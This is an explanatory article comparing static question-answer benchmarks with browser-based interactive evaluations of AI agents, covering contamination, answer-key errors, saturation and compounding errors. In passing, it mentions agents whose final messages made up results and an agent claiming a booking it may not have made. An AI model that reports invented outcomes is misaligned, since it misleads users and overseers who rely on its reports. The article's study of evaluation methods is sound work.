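# Testing AI agents in a web browser, compared with static question-answer benchmarks

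## What a static benchmark and a browser-based test consist of

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, together with software that lets it act over many steps. It might open web pages, run searches or edit files. Researchers test these systems in two main ways. A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions. The model answers each one once, a program marks the answers against a stored key, and nothing in the test changes in response. In an interactive evaluation, each action changes what the agent sees next, and the tester scores the agent's steps or their result. Many interactive evaluations take place in a web browser, where the agent has to click, type and react to what happens.

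Static benchmarks came first. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, earlier language models were tested mainly with one prompt and one response, and tests over many turns spread as the models improved. Some tests now draw on psychology. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ChildAgentEval, a set of web tasks modelled on an intelligence test for children. In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents took part in ten behavioural experiments through an ordinary browser.

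### Questions, answers and a key

The smallest unit of a static benchmark is the item, a question plus its key, the stored correct answer. An item might ask which gas plants take in during photosynthesis, offer four options, and carry the key "carbon dioxide". The testing program sends the question to the model as text, reads the reply and gives a point if the reply matches the key. Where the answers are longer, a person or a second model compares each one with a reference answer or a list of criteria. For *N* items with answers *y*₁ … *y*ₙ and keys *k*₁ … *k*ₙ, the score is an average:

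score = (1/*N*) · Σ *m*(*yᵢ*, *kᵢ*)

Here *m* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A model with 830 matches on 1,000 items scores 83%.

In a static benchmark, each question stays the same regardless of how the model answered earlier ones. Testers can therefore run the questions in any order, or all at once, and give the same set to another model a year later. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for more careful interactive testing, but they acknowledge that static benchmarks give comparable, repeatable results and advise against turning every test into an expensive simulation.

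### One cycle of a browser test

BrowserGym is open software that puts several web-agent tests behind a common interface. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a click on the button that upvotes the first post on a discussion site.

The harness (some papers say "scaffold") is the software that connects the model to the browser. It shows the page to the model and turns the model's output into clicks and keystrokes. It first collects an observation, which in BrowserGym contains the user's instruction, a list of the open tabs and the current page. The page is available both as a screenshot and as text. The text can be the page structure (DOM), which is the browser's internal list of the page's elements, or the accessibility tree, a similar outline that browsers maintain for screen readers. The agent's developer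 decides whether the model receives the image, the text or both.

The model replies with an action. BrowserGym numbers every element on the page, so if the upvote button is number 169, the model can write `click("169")`. It can also give a position on the screen, as in `mouse_click(x=121, y=197)`, or write a few lines of code that find the button and press it. Commercial systems offer much the same actions. OpenAI lists clicking, double-clicking, scrolling, typing, pressing keys, dragging, moving the pointer, waiting and taking a screenshot.

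The harness then has to carry out the action in a real browser. BrowserGym and ChildAgentEval both do this with Playwright, a software library that lets a program control Chromium (the open-source base of Google's Chrome), Firefox or WebKit (the engine of Apple's Safari). Website developers use it to check their own pages, and its makers now promote it for AI agents too. Before clicking, Playwright waits until the instruction matches exactly one element and that element is visible, stationary, enabled and not covered by something else, according to *Auto-waiting*, a page of its documentation. If a time limit passes first, the action fails with an error.

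In BrowserGym, such errors go back to the model. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show an agent that tries to click the "Google Search" button while the auto-complete menu covers it. Playwright raises an error, and the message becomes part of the next observation, so the agent can try something else. If the click succeeds, the page changes; on the discussion site, the vote count might go up by one. Either way, the harness takes a new observation and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's developer documentation describe the same loop. In OpenAI's version, the model may return several actions at once, which the harness runs in order before it sends back a new screenshot.

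The full record of what an agent saw and did during one attempt is the trajectory. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, write it as

τ = (*o*₀, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*_T, *o*_T)

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. Unlike question 500 in a static benchmark, observation *o*₅ depends on what the agent did in steps one to five, so two agents with the same task may be looking at quite different pages by then. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. In that model the environment has an underlying state, which for a website includes its database and whatever lies below the edge of the screen. Each action moves the environment to a new state, and the agent receives only a partial view of it.

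A run ends when the agent reports that it has finished, correctly or not, or when it reaches a limit. Fernandez and colleagues stopped a session after 1,800 seconds, 500 steps or ten failed actions in a row. In their study, a step was one call to the model, which could produce up to five actions.

The last step is scoring. The agent's closing message is poor evidence of success. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. A program can check that kind of end state. For other tasks, the scorer, which may be a person or a second model, has to review the trajectory. The score reflects the model and the harness together, because the harness determines what the model receives and how its output reaches the page. Anthropic makes this point about agents in general, and Fernandez and colleagues make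 it about their own results.

### The Stroop task in both forms

In 1935 the psychologist John Ridley Stroop reported that people name the ink colour of a word more slowly when the word spells a different colour, such as RED in blue ink, than when the two match. Reading is so automatic that it interferes with naming the ink colour. Fernandez and colleagues use this task, which is not among the ten in CogArena, to illustrate how much depends on the way a test is presented to a model.

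In a static benchmark, the task is a sentence that describes the word RED printed in blue and asks the model to press the key for the ink colour. The correct answer is "blue". The model only has to understand the sentence and follow the instruction. Because the sentence states the ink colour, the model doesn't face the conflict between word and colour that makes the task hard for people.

In the browser version, a small cross appears on the screen, followed by the word itself in blue, and the agent has two seconds to respond. It has to identify the ink colour from an image while ignoring the spelling, and hold back the answer that the spelling suggests, which psychologists call inhibition. It also has to get past the instruction screens, notice that a new trial has begun, and press a key that the page accepts. The two seconds include the time taken to send the screenshot to the model and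 return its reply, so meeting the deadline depends on the speed of the servers as well as the agent's attention.

The browser version also yields more data. The sentence gives one mark, right or wrong, while a run of trials on screen gives a response and a response time for each trial. In human data, these show patterns that accuracy alone would miss. People slow down after making an error and when the word and ink disagree, though disagreement slows them less if the previous trial had one as well. Whether a model has any automatic habit of reading that it would need to hold back is an open question, which one could investigate by looking for similar patterns in its responses.

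Fernandez and colleagues say that the two versions may test different things and that "neither necessarily includes the other", which seems right. Someone who reads no English would fail the written item but, once a friend had explained the keys, would find the coloured words easy, and easier than a native speaker does. An agent might also be able to do the browser version without seeing the colours. If the harness passes on the page structure, the colour may appear there as text, for instance as a style setting of "blue", which makes the trial similar to the written item.

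### Construct and validity

In psychology, a construct is the ability or tendency that a tester wants to measure. Validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score, so the same score can support one conclusion well and another hardly at all. For example, if a model gets every written Stroop item right, that is good evidence that it can follow written instructions about colours, but almost no evidence that it can hold back a habitual response, because nothing in the items would have provoked one.

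Moving a task into a browser does not ensure that it measures the intended ability. An agent that fails half the trials may have answered with the word instead of the ink color, misread the image, pressed a key that the page did not accept, or replied after the time limit of two and a half seconds. Only the first of these errors involves inhibition, and the total score does not separate it from the others. Shen and colleagues, who turned children's tasks into web pages, made "construct preservation" one of their design principles, meaning that the interactive task should still require the ability that the original was built to test.

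The scoring matters as much as the task. Xuan and colleagues point out that some tests record an agent's whole trajectory but score only whether it succeeded at the end. Such a score can support the claim that the agent gets a job done, but the recoveries must also be scored to support the claim that it notices its mistakes and recovers from them.

### How web tests developed, and three things that get confused

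Browser tests of this kind go back to *World of Bits* (2017), in which Shi, Karpathy and colleagues had agents complete web tasks with keyboard and mouse actions. It included MiniWoB, a collection of small synthetic pages, each built around a simple interaction. Mind2Web followed in 2023 with recordings of people carrying out more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real sites. WebArena gave agents working sites that the testers host themselves. According to *WebForge* (2026), it has four applications and 812 tasks, with programs that check the results. WebVoyager (2024) sent agents to 15 live public websites, which their owners may change at any time. More recent tests again use pages the tester controls, but on a larger scale. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) describes REAL, from 2025, as a set of deterministic simulations of real websites, in which the same action always has the same effect.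 Pham-Dinh and colleagues built 65 sites that log every request an agent sends, and *WebHarbor* (2026) offers 153 rebuilt sites where agents can log in and make changes that persist.

Whether a test is interactive is a separate question from whether it is live, though people often treat the two as the same. A test is interactive if the agent's actions change what comes next, and live if someone outside the test runs the site. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 19 earlier benchmarks on both counts. Nine were interactive and live, eight (including WebArena) were interactive but not live, and two were neither. Those last two still used pages from real websites. In Mind2Web, for example, the model predicts the next action on a saved copy of a page, and a wrong prediction has no effect on what comes next. Realistic pages therefore don't make a test interactive, and neither does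 a large number of turns. Xuan and colleagues describe a scripted dialogue whose later prompts are fixed in advance, so the model's replies can't change them.

Question-answer tests that let the model search the web are a third kind of test. The best-known example is BrowseComp, whose questions are hard to answer and easy to mark. *WebForge* cites scores of 0.6% for GPT-4o and 51.5% for Deep Research, an OpenAI system built for long searches, so skill at searching matters a great deal. Xuan and colleagues count BrowseComp as interactive, which is partly justified because each search result shapes the next search. But the scorer only compares a short final answer with a stored one, as in a static benchmark, and a model could attempt the questions with a search tool that returns plain text. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can find an obscure fact, but weak evidence that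 it could fill in a booking form.

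## Why scores on static question-answer benchmarks can mislead

Suppose a model solves 84% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and its developer announces that it is good at competition mathematics. The score describes what happened on 30 problems, while the announcement is about an ability. To get from one to the other, the developer has to assume that:

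- the problems were new to the model;
- the answer key is right;
- a correct answer requires the ability;
- the problems cover the ability, and not only one corner of it;
- the scale still has room at the top, if the claim is that this model beats another.

Each assumption fails on some widely used benchmarks, and researchers have measured by how much. When an assumption fails, every model's score may rise or fall by a similar amount, which misleads anyone judging whether a model is good enough for a job. The failure may also change the models' ranking and so mislead people choosing between them.

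### Test items in the training data

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, which is called contamination, a model may score well by remembering them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) looked for overlaps between popular benchmarks and DCLM-baseline, a large training corpus whose text ends in 2022. It flagged 27.7% of the items in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. These percentages don't measure how many points a model gained from the overlap.

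Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, estimated the gain by writing new problems that need the same calculations as the old ones. They had GPT-5 turn each original problem into a question with blanks, a generator that fills the blanks with valid values, and a short program that computes the answer. For example, if Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob in the original, the new version changes the names and numbers, and the program subtracts. Given the original numbers, the program had to reproduce the known answer. Sixteen models then answered each old and new problem five times. The table gives their average accuracy.

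| Benchmark | Original problems | Fresh variants | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME (very hard, little used) | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

The difference in how long the problems had been in circulation explains the pattern of score drops well, whereas added difficulty from the rewriting does not. The new problems could be harder, because people who write competition problems choose numbers that work out neatly and a generator may not. But scores on Beyond-AIME hardly moved after the same rewriting, although its problems are at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME. Scores also fell twice as much on the 2024 problems as on the 2025 ones, although the edits were about the same size, and this held when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus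 4.6 wrote the variants instead of GPT-5. This explanation is still an inference from the models' behaviour, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that confirming it would take the training data, which only the developers have. All 16 models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have come out since, so the figures are better evidence of how a test ages than of what AI can now do in mathematics.

It is less clear whether contamination changes how models rank. In the AIME 2024 comparison, GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. Some of that is probably chance, because the comparison used only 30 original questions and 60 variants. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and removed those they found, which left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

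Using a recent exam doesn't guarantee that its questions are new to a model. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, found that problems similar to eight from AIME 2025 were available online.

### Errors in the answer key

If a share ρ of the answers in a benchmark's key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − ρ. To score higher, it would have to give some of the wrong answers in the key. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) describes a review in which 14 experts re-marked 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% were faulty, with 57% faulty in one subject.

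Harder tests are harder to mark. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Outside specialists reviewed each question, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. The researchers passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 after two teams had independently proposed repairs, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, so they don't affect the marking.

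One wrong answer key concerned speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models. A draft model proposes the next word, and a target model accepts it with probability min(1, *P*_target / *P*_draft), where *P* is the probability each model gives the word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The answer key gave a rate below 1 because of small numerical differences between the routines that run on the hardware, so a model that reasoned correctly from the definition lost the point.

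With the corrections, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.35% to 43.3% on the whole exam, and from 14.44% to 52.48% on the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the wording or the key. The second gain needs some caution because reviewers found faulty questions partly through disagreement between the models and the key, so this subset was bound to be full of answers that had been marked wrong. The gain on the whole exam doesn't have that selection effect, but it would be too large if the experts leaned towards the models' answers when they wrote the new keys.

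Zhai and colleagues list scores for seven models, and the models' order on the whole exam is the same before and after correction, except that the new answer keys break one tie. The old scores were therefore a poor measure of each model's knowledge but a fairly good guide to their ranking. On other tests, correction has changed the rankings more. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected questions that ask a system to write a database query, and found only a weak correlation between the old and new rankings.

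Errors in answer keys also spread, because new benchmarks often borrow questions from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) into later datasets, where they sometimes appeared in many generated variants of the same question.

### Right answers without the question

Multiple-choice questions are meant to require knowledge of a subject or reasoning about it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. On items it had not trained on, the model scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, or four times the chance rate. On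 the second version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with two options per question, it scored 83%.

The wrong options must therefore differ from the right ones in ways that have nothing to do with the question. In MMLU-Pro, this may be because GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options, to increase the number of options per question from four to ten. Machine-written answers may have a recognisable style.

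These figures show that clues exist, but they don't show that models rely on them. Chandak and colleagues trained their small model specifically to find the clues. Without that training, it got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can also see the question may not need the clues.

Balepur and colleagues raise a further objection, which is that a model can sometimes work out the missing question. Suppose the options are foam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A test taker might choose the can because it's the only drink, which is a cheap trick. But one might also guess that the question is about recycling, and then choose the can because it's the one that can be recycled, which takes the knowledge that the item was meant to test. So they asked three leading models to answer from the options and to guess the question as well. They counted an item as having a shortcut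 only if the models got the answer right and the question wrong. On TruthfulQA, this cut the apparent share of shortcut items from 83% to 6%. (That the first figure matches Chandak and colleagues' result is a coincidence, since the methods differ.)

The 6% may be too low. Balepur and colleagues also found 47% of TruthfulQA online, so a model that seems to guess the question may have memorized it, in which case the item fails for a different reason. Still, their objection seems right in general. Accuracy without the question is an upper limit on how much of a given model's accuracy comes from shallow clues, and the true figure could be far lower.

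Multiple-choice scores can mislead even when the options contain no clues, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B solve hard mathematics problems with and without options. Agreement between the multiple-choice marks and a strict check of the free answers was 0.26 on Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was marked right with the options and wrong without them. People who use a chatbot rarely supply four candidate answers, so the score without options is the relevant one for most practical claims.

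### What the items cover

Even when a benchmark has new questions, a correct answer key and no shortcuts, its questions may poorly represent the ability being tested. For example, students take the AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. According to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a test made only of such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

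That remark comes from the largest review so far of construct validity in language-model benchmarks. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used keyword searches, screening by a language model and a manual check to find 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. Then 29 experts reviewed these papers using a fixed list of questions.

| What the reviewers recorded | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
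|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% (47.8% of these definitions are contested) |
| Items chosen only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Items chosen partly for that reason | a further 27.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| An uncertainty estimate or statistical test when comparing models | 16.0% |
| Some evidence that the benchmark measures its construct | 53.4% |

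On 46 papers that two reviewers read, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the percentages are approximate. Still, only 16% of the benchmarks indicated whether the gaps between the models they ranked were larger than chance would produce, and it would take a very large error to make that share acceptable.

Bean and colleagues applied their checklist to GSM8K as an example, and it did fairly well. Its makers describe what it contains, wrote the problems from scratch and compared models over several runs. Its scores are good evidence of how well models solve grade-school mathematics problems, but people have cited them as evidence of logical reasoning in general, which about 8,000 word problems on topics like shopping and sharing can't cover.

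Comparing how different benchmarks rank models can also help check what they cover. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in much the same order, and a reasoning benchmark should agree less with a knowledge benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that share a safety label, such as bias, often agreed only weakly, so "bias" may mean something different from one test to the next. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with each other.

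The second finding has more than one explanation. Strong models tend to be better than weak ones at nearly everything, so even tests of separate abilities would rank models similarly, just as people who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the others. We therefore can't tell from the rankings whether reasoning and knowledge are the same thing, but either way, a high rank on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of anything specific to reasoning.

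Individual tests can be even worse measures of what they are meant to test. BBQ is a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, but ranking models by their BBQ accuracy gives an order closer to that of reasoning benchmarks than to that of other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in developers' reports on new commercial models. A developer could therefore improve the published bias score by improving the model's reasoning, without making the model any less biased.

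### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close together near the top that it can no longer separate them. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) dates the saturation of MMLU to December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8%. Errors in MMLU's answer key make that score look even closer to the limit. If about 6.5% of the questions are faulty, a model that knew every correct answer might score only about 93.5%.

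Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that chance could produce. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores and *n* is the number of items, their saturation index *S* is

SE = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n* )

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

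An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high or very high saturation.

The estimate that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The usual formula divides the variance by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide it by √*n* to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. On a 1,000-item test where the top model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%, the saturation index is about 0.89 (high) with √*n* and about 0.03 (low) with *n*. When Akhtar and colleagues tried both versions, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The benchmarks' relative saturation is therefore more reliable than the count of saturated benchmarks.

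They also report that older benchmarks and smaller ones are more saturated. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, since fewer items mean more noise and a higher index. The effect of age is modest, with 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age alone was not statistically significant.

Contamination makes saturation worse. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are the most likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones and fewer copies of those circulate. On an old benchmark, the useful information may then come from a few hard questions that the models haven't seen, and an average over all the questions mostly hides it.

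Saturation can also be good news. As Akhtar and colleagues point out, if a test is valid and every leading model gets nearly everything right, the models can do the task. But it is then a mistake to keep treating a half-point difference in scores as a sign of progress.

### Which faults a better static test can cure

Most of these problems have remedies that keep the test static. The best remedy for contamination is probably to replace the items. Cheng and colleagues spent about $100 converting all 1,319 GSM8K problems and about $11 on each AIME problem. They could then generate each new variant by running a short program once. The method works only where a program can compute the answer, which rules out most questions about history or law.

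Hiding the test items is more common, but it helps less than one might hope. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set deals with only one. Another kind happens during the test itself, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is released. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a model with a search tool, which may find the question online and copy the answer. The five categories need more work, since two outside coders who applied them to published documents agreed little better than chance. Hidden items don't seem to delay saturation either, though Akhtar and colleagues had only four private benchmarks in their sample, too few to settle the question.

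Rechecking a benchmark's answer key corrects most of its errors, but it takes experts' time and introduces a few new mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked 100 of the MMLU questions that the 14 experts had already checked. The two groups agreed on 99, and on the other, one of the 14 had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Removing the answer options stops models from using shortcuts in them. Chandak and colleagues give the model only the question, and a second model checks whether its answer means the same as the stored one. On the mathematics problems, even a very small checking model agreed almost perfectly with the strict check (π = 0.97, against 0.26 for multiple choice). This method cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer answers when given options. It also left more room for scores to improve. On GPQA-Diamond,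 a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model tested got about 60%.

However, many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. Dropping those questions removed more than half of the items and left a set weighted more towards science and engineering. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test answers meant to fool the checker, such as a vague one that could match several keys.

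Benchmark designers usually respond to saturation by making questions harder, which can introduce new flaws. The extra options in MMLU-Pro lowered scores as intended, but Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of items with an implausible wrong option rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option from 10% to 22%. Part of the fall in scores therefore came from models having to choose between two correct answers. For example, one item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but one of the new options marked wrong is "does not change".

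Cheng and colleagues avoided this by using code to compute the answers to their harder variants. Models averaged 84.91% on 14 AIME problems, but only 58.57% on the hardest variants of those problems. But experts accepted only three-quarters of the harder variants at first, and the method made one set of olympiad problems easier.

Testers can also learn more from existing questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many benchmarks on a single scale of difficulty, so a model that is too capable for one test can still be compared with others through a harder one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines how models reach their answers. A judge model read pairs of transcripts from easy items, all solved correctly, and judged which showed more ability. Those judgments predicted results on harder items with about a fifth of the error of a baseline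 that assumes every new model has the average ability of the older ones. That baseline is easy to beat, and judgments based on models from late 2024 failed to anticipate how capable the first reasoning models of early 2025 would be. Still, the result is good evidence that two models with the same perfect score can differ in ability.

Poor coverage is the hardest of these faults to fix, because someone must first define the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Careful sampling of questions can then fix the coverage without any testing in a browser.

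Static questions can't test whether an agent notices and corrects its own mistakes as it works. Suppose an agent booking a train picks the wrong date and, three pages later, sees a price that makes no sense. A good agent notices the mistake, goes back and fixes the date without losing the passenger details. A question writer can describe this situation and ask what to do next, and a good answer is evidence that the model knows how to deal with an error when someone points it out. But the answer doesn't show whether the agent would have noticed the error itself, or how often it picks wrong dates. Adding more questions wouldn't help much, because the writer would have to know in advance which mistakes each agent would make. Recordings of people browsing, such as those in Mind2Web, have the same limit.

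Models that reason at length before answering can catch their own errors, as their transcripts show, and a static test can measure this skill. But Xuan and colleagues don't count it as interaction, because nothing outside the model changes when it abandons a line of reasoning. An agent that notices an error after submitting a form may have to cancel a booking.

### What static tests remain the right tool for

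Xuan and colleagues also write that fixed questions work well when the question contains most of the information needed to judge the answer, the answer is the natural thing to judge, and nothing later in the test depends on that answer. Tests of knowledge meet all three conditions.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a current example, tests, for each language, whether language models know the linguistic facts on which early reading lessons depend. Some items offer four options and require only a letter. Others require a short answer, which a second model compares strictly with the stored one. A typical user might be an education ministry checking whether a model knows the basic facts about a language's sounds and spelling before anyone builds a reading tool on it. Fixed questions provide the most direct evidence available for that purpose. Because the questions stay the same, any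 change in the score comes from the model and not from a change in a website's layout.

The earlier assumptions still need checking, above all the answer key, because a language with few speakers has fewer experts who can correct the key. Moving the questions into a browser would not help with that. It would mix clicking and page-reading errors into a measure of knowledge, and add the marking problems of interactive tests. If the ministry later wanted to know whether a reading tutor built on the model detects when a child is confused and tries a different explanation, the fixed questions would be of little use, because what the child says next depends on what the tutor just said.

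## Why letting the agent act gives different evidence

In most browser tasks, each step depends on the one before, so one mistake can lead to others. Supporters of interactive testing argue that fixed questions miss how these errors build up. They also argue that some skills, such as recovering from a mistake or knowing when to stop, only show over several steps, and that a model's answer about what it would do can differ from what it does. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

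### How small errors add up

Suppose a booking takes 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the booking, the chance of success is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that gets 95% of steps right would fail almost two in three bookings that take 20 steps. Raising its accuracy to 98% per step adds only three points to a score that counts steps, but it raises the success rate on those bookings from 36% to 67%. To complete 90% of them, the agent would have to get about 99.5% of the steps right.

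In practice, neither assumption holds. Agents can undo many of their mistakes, for example by going back a page or correcting a form. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of its steps but notices and repairs four out of five, only 1% of its steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and its success rate on a 20-step task is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

Agents can also get stuck, because one that misreads a button may misread it on every retry. Retrying then helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. The success rate can even fall below 36%, because an agent that is 95% accurate on tidy pages may become less accurate as it works. After ten steps without a fatal mistake, it may still have left a form half filled or opened a menu that hides part of the page. If its accuracy then drops to 85% for the last ten steps, it completes only 0.95¹⁰ × 0.85¹⁰, or about 12%, of the bookings.

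These numbers are invented, but they show that an agent with 95% accuracy on single steps could have a success rate as low as 12% or as high as 82%. Testers have to let a particular agent run to find out its actual rate.

### Marking each step against a recording

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that because Mind2Web uses saved pages, an agent can't explore a site and can only follow the path that one person took. Suppose the task is to find the cheapest blue jacket in a medium, and the person chose the colour, then the size, and then sorted by price. An agent that sorted by price first and then chose the colour and size would find the same jacket, but its first step would count as wrong because it doesn't match the recording.

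This makes the score too low, but using a recording also makes it too high as a guide to whole tasks. A wrong step has no effect on the next page, so the agent never has to notice the error or work around it, and it can't wander into a part of the site where it does worse. The recording also determines when the task ends. Because the two biases have opposite effects, the score alone doesn't show whether an agent would do better or worse on the real site.

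Saved pages let developers test changes to an agent quickly, but the recordings go out of date. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 of the Mind2Web tasks, 47% were no longer possible or had a recorded path that no longer worked.

### Three hundred tasks on live websites

Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They kept 167 of the original tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from an earlier live version and wrote 75 new ones for busy sites. They left out tasks with unclear instructions and sites that block automated visitors. They graded the tasks by the number of steps a person needs. The 83 easy tasks take up to five steps, the 143 medium ones take six to ten, and the 74 hard ones take at least 11.

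Six agents each started on the right website and were told not to use Google Search, so that the results would reflect how well they could navigate the site. At least two people judged every attempt from the screenshots and the list of actions, and a third settled disagreements.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
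| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

These results, from early 2025, were far below those developers had reported. Operator and Browser Use had scored close to 90% on WebVoyager. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, did as well as three newer agents.

WebVoyager is also interactive and live, so this gap is not between static and interactive testing. Xue and colleagues explain much of it with a deliberately simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, so about half of that test was close to question answering with a search engine. On Online-Mind2Web the same agent solved 22% of tasks, including about half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones. WebVoyager's automatic marking also gave credit for final messages in which agents had made things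 up. Even a test on real websites may require very little interaction, so its designers need to check how much of it a simple search can solve.

The agents succeeded much less often on longer tasks. Average success fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard. Together with the overall scores, these drops imply averages of about 66%, 34% and 19%. Errors that build up from step to step would produce this kind of fall. But longer tasks also tend to have more conditions, some of which may be hard to meet even on their own, so the figures don't isolate the effect of length.

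In the same study, filter and sorting errors accounted for 57.7% of Operator's failures, such as setting the wrong price range or never applying a filter. Another 19.6% were navigation errors, and the rest included misunderstood tasks and missed steps, such as filling in a form without pressing "Submit". Operator had particular trouble with numbers and dates. If asked directly which price range to enter for "$25 to $200", the model behind it would probably answer correctly. More likely, it lost track of the condition while handling the rest of the site, which a direct question would not reveal.

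### Recovery, exploration and stopping

Xue and colleagues found signs of agents both recovering from mistakes and getting stuck. Operator regularly rechecked the task's requirements and corrected missing or wrong filters unprompted. Other agents repeated the same action or gave up early when something unexpected happened. For Operator, Browser Use and Claude 3.7, failed attempts took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, mainly because of repeated actions and pop-up windows.

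To compare how much the agents explored, the researchers divided the number of steps an agent took by the number a person needed, and averaged over the tasks it completed:

*E* = (1/|*T*|) · Σ *Sᵢ*/*Ŝᵢ*

The score compares the agent's step count with a person's on each completed task. Operator scored 2.6 and spent up to 44 minutes on a difficult task. The other agents scored about 1.0 because they tended to commit to one route, and they often reached dead ends.

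Two features of the comparison make it hard to conclude that exploration made Operator better. The average leaves out failed tasks, and the weaker agents succeeded mostly on easy tasks, where there is little room for detours. The step limits also differed, with SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E having to stop after 25 steps. At Operator's pace, a task that takes a person 11 steps would take about 29, so these three could not have explored as much even if their models tended to.

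These observations also don't show how often Operator caught its own mistakes, which we need to know for the earlier calculation. Few tests measure this. In a selection of interactive benchmarks mapped by Xuan and colleagues, most score task success, while few score recovery or robustness.

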